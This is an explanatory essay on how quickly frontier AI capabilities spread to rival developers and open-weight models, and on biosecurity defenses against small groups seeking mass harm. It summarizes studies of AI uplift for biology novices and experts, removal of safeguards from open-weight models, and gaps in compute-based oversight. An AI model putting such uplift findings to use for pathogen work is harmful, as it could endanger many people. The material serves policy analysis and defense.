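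## How fast do rivals and defenders catch up with the best AI?

In 2026, software makers who got a powerful AI model early, and had the staff to use it, mostly kept ahead of attackers. Whether other defenders can do the same depends on how fast AI spreads to rival developers, onto cheaper hardware, and into use by organizations. Rival developers now match a leading model within months. A capability may take a couple of years to get from a giant computing cluster to a laptop, and a large army or hospital system may need much longer to reorganize around it.

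### American, Chinese and open-weight models

Researchers measure the gap in months by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best and counting the time since. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* makes models easier to compare by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* That estimate uses public release dates, but Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

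Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is similar. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In September Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete in half their attempts.

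Mozilla also found that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in 11 to 15 months, depending on which rate one uses to convert the gap into task length.

That already looks doubtful. In September the best open model was three points behind the leader on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. A few weeks later the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of the difference arose because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, but American developers had also released much better models. Chinese developers, meanwhile, were losing access to rented American chips, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that they may fall nine months behind.

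The gap looks trivial by other measurements. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3 percent behind US models in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index describes the gap as effectively closed.

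| Measured by | What it compared | Date in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Best American and Chinese models | March | 2.7% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier | Middle of the year | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Task lengths of open and closed models | September | 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Scores on the LiveBench test | October | 3% |
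| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Late in the year | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late in the year | 65 points to 47 |

Percentage scores are a poor measure of a lead because, as models approach the top of a test, even large differences in ability produce small differences in score. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while commentators keep announcing that China is catching up or winning. Estimates of the lead in time agree much more closely, ranging from four to nine months.

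Individual models lose their lead even faster, usually to another American developer. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. From February 2024 the top model changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By comparison, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Ngāpuhi's lead in muskets lasted about ten.

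### How followers keep up

The gap would probably be wider if Chinese developers had to work everything out for themselves. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so by this estimate an American developer that gave up half its computing power would lose only a little over three months of its lead.

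IFP thinks Chinese developers recover about half of the 13 months through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. There is little evidence for this, and several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can also buy last year's training data for much less than it first cost, copy methods that others have shown to work, or steal secrets.

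American companies are trying to stop this. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But Anthropic can't easily hide the code its models write or the actions they take on a customer's computer, and Chinese developers can learn from those.

With earlier weapons, copying could close the gap. Once Waikato warriors had muskets, theirs were as good as anyone's. But an AI developer that relies on a rival's models can stay six months behind for years, and it slows down when the rival does.

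### The falling price of a fixed capability

A rival state has to chase a moving target, but someone who wants only one particular capability can wait for it to get cheaper. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. If a training run costs *C* today, then

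cost after *t* years = *C* / 6^*t*

A $100 million training run would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $460,000 after three. Computing power is also getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that a dollar buys twice as much of it every two years. Together, the two trends cut the price about 8.5-fold a year, so the same run would cost around $160,000 after three years.

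Costs fell more slowly in earlier examples. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, nearly a fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that, roughly a threefold fall each year. The sixfold rate is a recent estimate and may not last.

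The price of using a trained model has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75 percent on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year just after a capability first appears, then slows to about fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors offer it.

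Two readers of their article doubt that these prices reflect the real cost. One points out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. Another thinks useful work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expects those costs to fall much more slowly. This second objection is serious for a hospital but matters less to a criminal who can tolerate many failures.

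Cheap access through a company's website is also different from having the model, because the company can watch what its customers do and cut them off. Someone who wants a model that nobody can switch off must run an open-weight one, and the best of these are enormous. The files of Kimi K3, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialized chips. On the Artificial Analysis index in September, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. So for an attacker with one good computer, the delay is longer than the four months Mozilla measured.

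### Wider access and a higher frontier

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily bring small developers closer to large ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of making computation more efficient. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone can get a better model for the same budget. The largest developer therefore gets a better model while more people gain access to its old capability.

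Suppose a developer with $100 million has just trained the first model with some dangerous capability. If budgets stay fixed and everyone learns the new methods at once, other developers reach it as follows.

| Budget | Wait if costs fall 6-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 8.5-fold a year | Computation the $100 million developer can then afford, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 10 times |
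| $1 million | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 100 times |
| $100,000 | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 1,000 times |
| $10,000 | 5.1 years | 4.3 years | 10,000 times |

In practice budgets grow. The cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. So the leaders are pulling further ahead in computing power even as their old capabilities spread.

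How much a better model helps depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds little and latecomers can catch up. But in share trading, a tiny speed advantage can win most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues hope that large developers will use their better models to defend everyone else against attacks that use older capabilities. That should work when a stronger model beats a weaker one, as it may in finding software flaws. If an attack already works about as well as it can, a better model helps the defender little.

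### Algorithms and the limits of counting chips

Computing power is also becoming a less reliable guide to what AI developers can build. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than outsiders had typically assumed. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

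His evidence includes *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further by rewarding success at tasks. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Most of the difference in scores must have come from the later training.

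This could help followers, who need fewer chips once they know the methods. But leaders publish much less than they used to, so new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, secrets leak, or someone else has the same idea. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but in 2023 revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

As AI models need less computing power to reach a given capability, it becomes harder to control AI by tracking large training runs. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, says a legal threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some powerful models, and the company now recommends 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that small, unmonitored clusters may already be able to train dangerous models, which would undermine proposed treaties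 that depend on inspecting computers. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic said only that most of its models used less than 10^26 operations, so the very best may have used more. Even so, a threshold that covers today's best models will miss equally capable ones a year or two later.

### Money, organization and electricity

An army or government agency that has a good model still has to put it to use. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Civilian demand makes an innovation cheaper. Change is harder for organizations that are old, define their job narrowly, or spend little on experiments.

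In 1918, Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but its navy went on treating carriers mainly as helpers for battleships. The United States and Japan did more to build their fleets around them. Few other navies could both afford carriers and learn to use them, so the leaders kept their advantage for a long time. Horowitz contrasts carriers with suicide bombing, which costs almost nothing. Even so, the Provisional IRA, an established group with its own way of fighting, never adopted it, while many newer groups did.

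The theory implies that as AI gets cheaper, money will matter less and organization more. The US Army, for example, could have afforded heavy bomber drones long before it bought any. But new or very small groups have little to reorganize. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organizational adoption.

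Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think carriers are too narrow a comparison. In *Engines of Power* (2023) they compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology, one that people can use for almost anything and keep improving for decades. They argue that such technologies affect military power broadly but late, and largely through the civilian economy. Countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain most, whether or not they invented it.

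The electrification of factories shows why the delay can be so long. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Motors didn't supply half the power until around 1920.

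If AI follows this pattern, a six-month gap between the best models is weak evidence of which country will be stronger in 2040. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to Business Today. Private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than 20 times what China disclosed, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending. It isn't obvious whether robots or investment will matter more.

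The analogy probably overstates the delay, since AI runs on networks and computers that most organizations already own, and AI agents can do some of the work of installing it. Armies in Ukraine adopted new drones within months when their survival depended on it. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani still expect the pace to depend more on people and organizations than on the models. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but note that it does much better at tasks with a checkable answer than at open-ended ones. Managers who can't check AI's work have good reason to adopt it slowly.

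### Adaptation buffers

Early warning would help defenders who need years to adjust. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that frontier models provide it, because they show what everybody will soon be able to do. During the adaptation buffer, the time before those abilities spread, governments could help power and water companies prepare for attacks, pay for defensive software built with the best models, and plan how to recover if an attack succeeds. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

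She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, or forecasters could by predicting it earlier. If testing gives six months' warning before the first frontier model has a dangerous capability, and open-weight models gain it five months after that, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five. That would be enough to patch a lot of software, but hardly enough to replace a power grid's control systems.

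Toner isn't optimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast, because several new dangers might then arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also acknowledges that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is much less hopeful about adapting to an AI that its developers can't control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves.

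### Non-proliferation or resilience

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather keep dangerous models away from terrorists altogether. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for governments to track advanced chips, for developers to guard their trained models against theft, and for technical safeguards that make models refuse to help with attacks. They argue, and Toner accepts, that some people want to kill as many others as they can, that a good enough model might let them, and that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions.

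She objects that any attempt to hold back a fixed AI capability permanently would become steadily more invasive and less effective. She compares AI to uranium in an imagined world where the amount needed for a nuclear bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

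Export restrictions can limit who builds a frontier cluster of several hundred thousand chips, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. To that end, Toner supports some of the measures that Hendrycks and his coauthors propose, and she favors delaying open releases by months or years. She suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation really want something similar and are more worried about AI takeover than about terrorists.

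Kapoor and Narayanan add that non-proliferation relies on one barrier. If a technical breakthrough makes powerful models cheap, that barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that has neglected its other defenses is in serious danger. They prefer to spread defenses across many institutions, so that one failure does less damage. They also think the controls would do harm. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

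The encryption case only partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because encryption mostly protects its users, and nobody can kill thousands of people with it. Their essay also contains a good argument against relying on resilience, which requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to spend money and work together. They admit that the American government is bad at organizing this, and take that as a reason to improve ordinary government. It could also be a reason to restrict the models, since one order to a few companies is easier to carry out than thousands of separate repairs.

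The two strategies are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because delay gives societies time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their November essay with Bommasani, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's dangers. That seems right, since a delay of a few months achieves little if nobody uses it.

### When catching up is good and when it is dangerous

Diffusion makes it harder for one state to dominate the others, but it also arms more attackers. Suppose each holder of a capability has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of using it for a catastrophic attack. If holders act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 0.2 percent with two holders and 63 percent with 1,000. Two rival states can also deter and watch each other and negotiate, which 1,000 unknown groups can't do reliably.

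The open-weight gap fell from as much as ten months in 2025 to as little as four in 2026. The leader therefore has less time to exploit an advantage over its rivals, but hospitals and power companies also have less time to prepare. Export controls and blocks on distillation tend to lengthen both periods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the American lead to be as large as possible so that the United States has room to slow down. Qian criticizes this position because nobody can say how large a lead would be enough.

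Holding back new models might ease the conflict. If American developers tested each model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer to learn from it, so ChinaTalk expects the real gap between them to stay about the same or even grow. Hospitals and software makers could use the extra time if developers gave them early access to the model. But for those six months, a few companies and whoever they chose to share with would have a capability that nobody else could match or examine.

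## Can defenses keep up with small groups seeking mass harm?

As AI spreads, many more people gain abilities that only a few governments or companies once had, and a few of those people may want to kill as many others as they can. Wei Dai objected that Tabarrok's argument that attackers also have something to defend doesn't cover someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, replied to Tabarrok that if attackers' need to defend themselves explains past stability, that is a reason to worry more about AI and biology, where the explanation doesn't apply.

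### Attackers with nothing to protect

Most of the ways states recover from a rival's new weapon don't work against an individual seeking mass harm. A state that copies its rival's missiles can threaten to retaliate with them, but owning one pathogen doesn't protect against another. States can't deter an attacker who is happy to die, or sign a treaty with someone they have never heard of. They have to catch the attacker beforehand or have protection that works.

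The objection applies to fewer attackers than it might seem to. Many terrorist groups have followers, territory or a cause they want the public to support, and a disease that killed their own side would work against their goals. Most governments renounced biological weapons in a 1972 treaty, partly because diseases are hard to aim, although the Soviet Union secretly kept a large program. Wei Dai has in mind individuals and small sects who would accept or even want everyone's death.

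We can learn little about small groups seeking mass harm from war statistics. Ben Stewart, who weakly agreed with Tabarrok about states, thought new weapons could still matter a great deal for violence by smaller groups. His example was homemade bombs, which are cheap to build and very expensive to guard against. Another commenter notes that rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people a lone killer can shoot in a given time. A crowd in a shopping street is no better protected than it was in 1700, but the rate of war deaths could still be flat because two armies with machine guns may be as evenly matched as two armies with muskets.

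### How long it takes to stop an outbreak

People worry most about biology because a contagious disease can keep spreading without further effort from the attacker. A bomb kills the people near it, whereas one infected traveler can start an outbreak on another continent. The damage depends on how fast the disease spreads and how fast defenders can detect it and develop and distribute a vaccine. Covid-19 is a recent example of how long those steps can take when money is almost unlimited.

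| Step | Date | Days since the first public report |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Wuhan report a cluster of pneumonia cases | December 31, 2019 | 0 |
| Scientists in China publish the virus's genome | January 11, 2020 | 11 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | January 13, 2020 | 13 |
| First volunteer receives it | March 16, 2020 | 76 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | November 9, 2020 | 314 |
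| Britain begins vaccinating the public | December 8, 2020 | 343 |
| Half of the world's people have had a dose | Early November 2021 | About 675 |

Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days once the virus's genome was public. Testing and manufacturing took most of the next eleven months, and by the time Britain began vaccinating, countries had reported more than 1.5 million deaths. Researchers had to inject tens of thousands of volunteers and wait for enough of them to catch the disease. AI may produce better designs, but it can't save much time on a step that took two days. Scientists had a head start from years of work on related viruses, which they might not have against an unfamiliar pathogen.

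The G7 governments have backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly infections double. If *N* people have the disease at the start and the number doubles every *d* days, then

infections after *t* days = *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose 100 people are infected when the 100 days begin. If infections double every five days, and in many cities early in 2020 they doubled at least that fast, there will be about 105 million by the end. If masks, cleaner air and caution stretch the doubling time to 20 days, there will be about 3,200. Real outbreaks slow as people stay home or become immune, so the first number is too high. But even a very fast vaccine would come too late unless something else had already slowed the disease.

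### How much AI helps novices

Until recently, someone who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen needed years of training or a team that had it. Researchers have tried to measure how much of that training AI can replace, and their results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience a range of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the comparison is a little unfair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.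 Nearly 90 percent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times. The novices seem to have ignored good advice or not known what to ask for.

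The largest trial in a real laboratory had a much less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the best AI models of the time, without the usual filters against dangerous requests, and the other half had only the internet. Nobody taught them laboratory methods. They used a harmless virus to work on separate tasks that together resembled making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

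The participants with AI did get further in most tasks. About 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so they can't rule out that AI made no difference or made success somewhat less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

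The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

There is also a dispute about why the participants failed. Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which a chatbot can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, participants had to plan an experiment on a computer before carrying it out. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group completed the planning step and that only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded at the bench.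 But only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with workable plans may have been as high as 41 percent.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. The people who planned well may also have been more careful in the hands-on work, so 41 percent is probably too high for the average novice. Even so, the trial is much weaker evidence of safety than it first appeared, and it tested models that are now about a year and a half old.

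### How much AI helps trained biologists

People with some training in biology may be more important to study than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that someone with basic university training in the subject could gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and notice some wrong answers. The United States alone awards over 130,000 biology degrees a year.

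The AI developers have tested people with more training, but only on writing plans, not on lab work. In April 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, none of them weapons experts, to spend up to 16 hours writing a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Even the best plan had two. Anthropic notes that even a perfect plan would be difficult for an expert to carry out.

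In a June exercise, six two-person teams used the newer Mythos 5 model to work on a defensive problem, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all of those with one, but this is weak evidence, since a random ordering of six teams would put two non-specialist teams on top one time in five. The time saved is more impressive, since the teams did in 16 hours what graders thought would normally have taken 40 to 95 working days.

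Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to its threshold for helping experts create new kinds of biological weapon, but had not crossed it. The model rarely produced original ideas and tended to continue with a bad plan even after identifying its flaws. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it filters the models' answers. In a September review of Anthropic's judgment on a later version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges the company to run larger trials with people and let outsiders assess the risks independently. Both requests are reasonable because Anthropic is judging whether its own product is too dangerous to sell.

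The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion. It says several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. It also says nobody knows how much practical obstacles still hold attackers back. The safeguards apply only while the developer controls the model. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview may already be available to download, and users can remove any safeguards it has.

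### Hands, materials and equipment

Someone with a good plan still needs a laboratory, supplies and the skill to use them. Hong and colleagues' study, known as the Active Site trial after the nonprofit that ran it, provided the laboratory and supplies, so it measured only part of the difficulty. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera describes the remaining steps as a chain in which every link must hold. If there are seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole effort succeeds less than 1 percent of the time.

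If an attack requires seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has a less than 1 percent chance of succeeding. AI that made only one step, such as planning, certain to succeed would double that chance, to less than 2 percent. But if AI raised the chance at every step to 80 percent, the attack would succeed 21 percent of the time, 27 times as often as before. Attackers can also repeat a step that fails. And if 100 groups each had the original chance of less than 1 percent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 54 percent.

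Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier hands-on skill is to misusing biology. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside somebody who already knows how. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts just to transfer small amounts of liquid accurately. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this lumps together very different skills. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, and learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about takes years, but they think the simplest kinds of misuse would not require that skill.

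The Active Site trial gives some support to both. Its organizers had to relax the test of liquid handling on the second day because so few people were passing. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Novices seem able to learn individual skills fairly quickly, but seem to have much more trouble getting a whole series of them right.

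Machines could eventually do some of the hands-on laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure with DNA. After the model corrected some errors in its code, all three runs worked. But AI models are still unreliable at planning laboratory work. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), produced an acceptable plan for only 27 percent of laboratory tasks and failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50. It usually had the necessary knowledge but skipped checks that an experienced biologist would make automatically. This weakness may not last, because developers can train models to check their work.

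AI agents can also operate specialized biology software, such as protein design programs. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that many chose a suitable program for a simple task about 80 percent of the time. The models did worse on questions that described a realistic project, and most could not run the programs consistently. Closed models often refused to help when the work involved viruses.

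### Why publishing helps defenders less in biology

Researchers who find something dangerous must decide whether to publish it. In computer security, they usually publish after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, critics cited this custom to argue that openness would help defenders most. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think the argument works well for software but may not elsewhere.

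They compare what attackers and defenders can do with published information. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and an automatic update then sends the fix to millions of computers. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it gives them little. In biology, a paper that explains how a virus becomes more dangerous may not lead to any defense. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine for it. Even when a vaccine is possible, someone has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

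Physical defenses are slow for similar reasons. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key that opens every door. Publishing the method immediately helped anyone who wanted to break in. The only simple, fully effective remedy he knew of was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks in offices and hotels one building at a time.

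Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that publication most helps attackers who can follow a published method but could not have invented it. Experts could have made the discovery themselves, and complete beginners can't use it. AI probably enlarges the group in between by explaining papers to people who could not have understood them alone.

Their description of software now looks too optimistic, because so many known flaws went unrepaired in 2026. Hospitals with old computers are more like the owners of those locks than like Microsoft. But some biological defenses are software. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA companies' screening programs missed them. The researchers told the companies privately before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

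### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people should speed up technologies that favor defense instead of slowing down all technology. He calls this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. It covers protection against armies, diseases, hackers and misinformation, and he prefers tools that people can use without supervision by a central authority. He and others with similar ideas support several kinds of defense against biological threats.

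*DNA-order screening* is meant to stop an attack before it begins. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialized companies, which can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. Screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Until recently, American companies screened mostly by choice. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed by Homeland Security Newswire, and biosecurity experts have given them cautious praise.

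*Protective equipment* and *air cleaning* work against airborne diseases in general, including ones that nobody has seen before. A government can stockpile reusable masks that filter out nearly all particles. Building owners can improve ventilation, install filters, or use far-ultraviolet lamps, whose light kills germs in the air but hardly penetrates skin. None of these has to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect *R* others, and two independent measures prevent shares *a* and *b* of those infections. The outbreak shrinks if

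*R* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) < 1

If each patient would infect an average of three others (*R* = 3), two measures that each halve infections cut that average to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. Two mediocre defenses can therefore stop an epidemic if enough people have them. This is an advantage over computer security, where a single missed flaw can be enough for an attacker.

*Early detection* means looking for new pathogens before hospitals fill up, for example by reading the genetic material in sewage or in samples from airline passengers. If a system spots an outbreak at a tenth of the size at which doctors would notice it, and infections double every five days, defenders gain about 17 days. That could be enough time to hand out masks, though not to make a vaccine.

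Chris Said, one of Tabarrok's readers, doubts that people would want to live with such defenses. He argues that if many attackers could each make new viruses, people might need hundreds of vaccines, because the immune system limits how well one vaccine can cover many diseases. He dislikes isolation too, and worries that sterilizing the air everywhere could cause immune problems or leave people more vulnerable when a germ did get through. There is little evidence about the long-term effects of sterilizing air this way. The first objection is the stronger one, since defenders could keep deaths low and still make life considerably worse.

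Money and time are more immediate obstacles. The International Monetary Fund estimates that Covid-19 cost the world economy more than $12 trillion in lost output. If Tabarrok's argument about aircraft carriers holds, countries facing such a loss will pay for any defense that costs less. So far they have spent a tiny fraction of that amount. One reason is that a country that prevents an outbreak pays the full cost, while every country benefits. Britain recently set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of its job is to speed up vaccine discovery. The lab is a useful start, but refitting a country's buildings would cost far more and take many years.

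### Can better defenses backfire?

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that biology currently favors attackers because pathogens spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organize very quickly. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his worry that renting a powerful model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people." He thinks new technology could shift the balance toward defense and wants AI to help, but until that happens he would rely mainly on preventing misuse.

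Covid-19 supports his view of the present balance. His conclusion also suits a company that sells closed models with safeguards, though that doesn't make it wrong. The weakness is that his safeguards cover only the companies that adopt them, so someone still has to build the other defenses.

The Course Correct, the newsletter that described how a defense can make its owner less safe, also makes a more basic criticism of Buterin's program. Its 2026 essay argues that supporters expect too much from inventions and neglect the political work of making allies, investigating threats and stopping attackers. Before World War I, many European leaders wrongly believed that attack had become easy. The newsletter argues that the mistake now is the opposite one, too much faith that new technology will make attack too difficult to try.

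Biological defenses are most dangerous when they protect only one state. A government that secretly vaccinated its own people could release a disease with less fear of infecting them, much as a missile shield makes a first strike more tempting. Defenses that every country shares don't create this imbalance. A vaccine with a published recipe, or a cheap germicidal lamp that anyone can buy, protects the target as well as the attacker.

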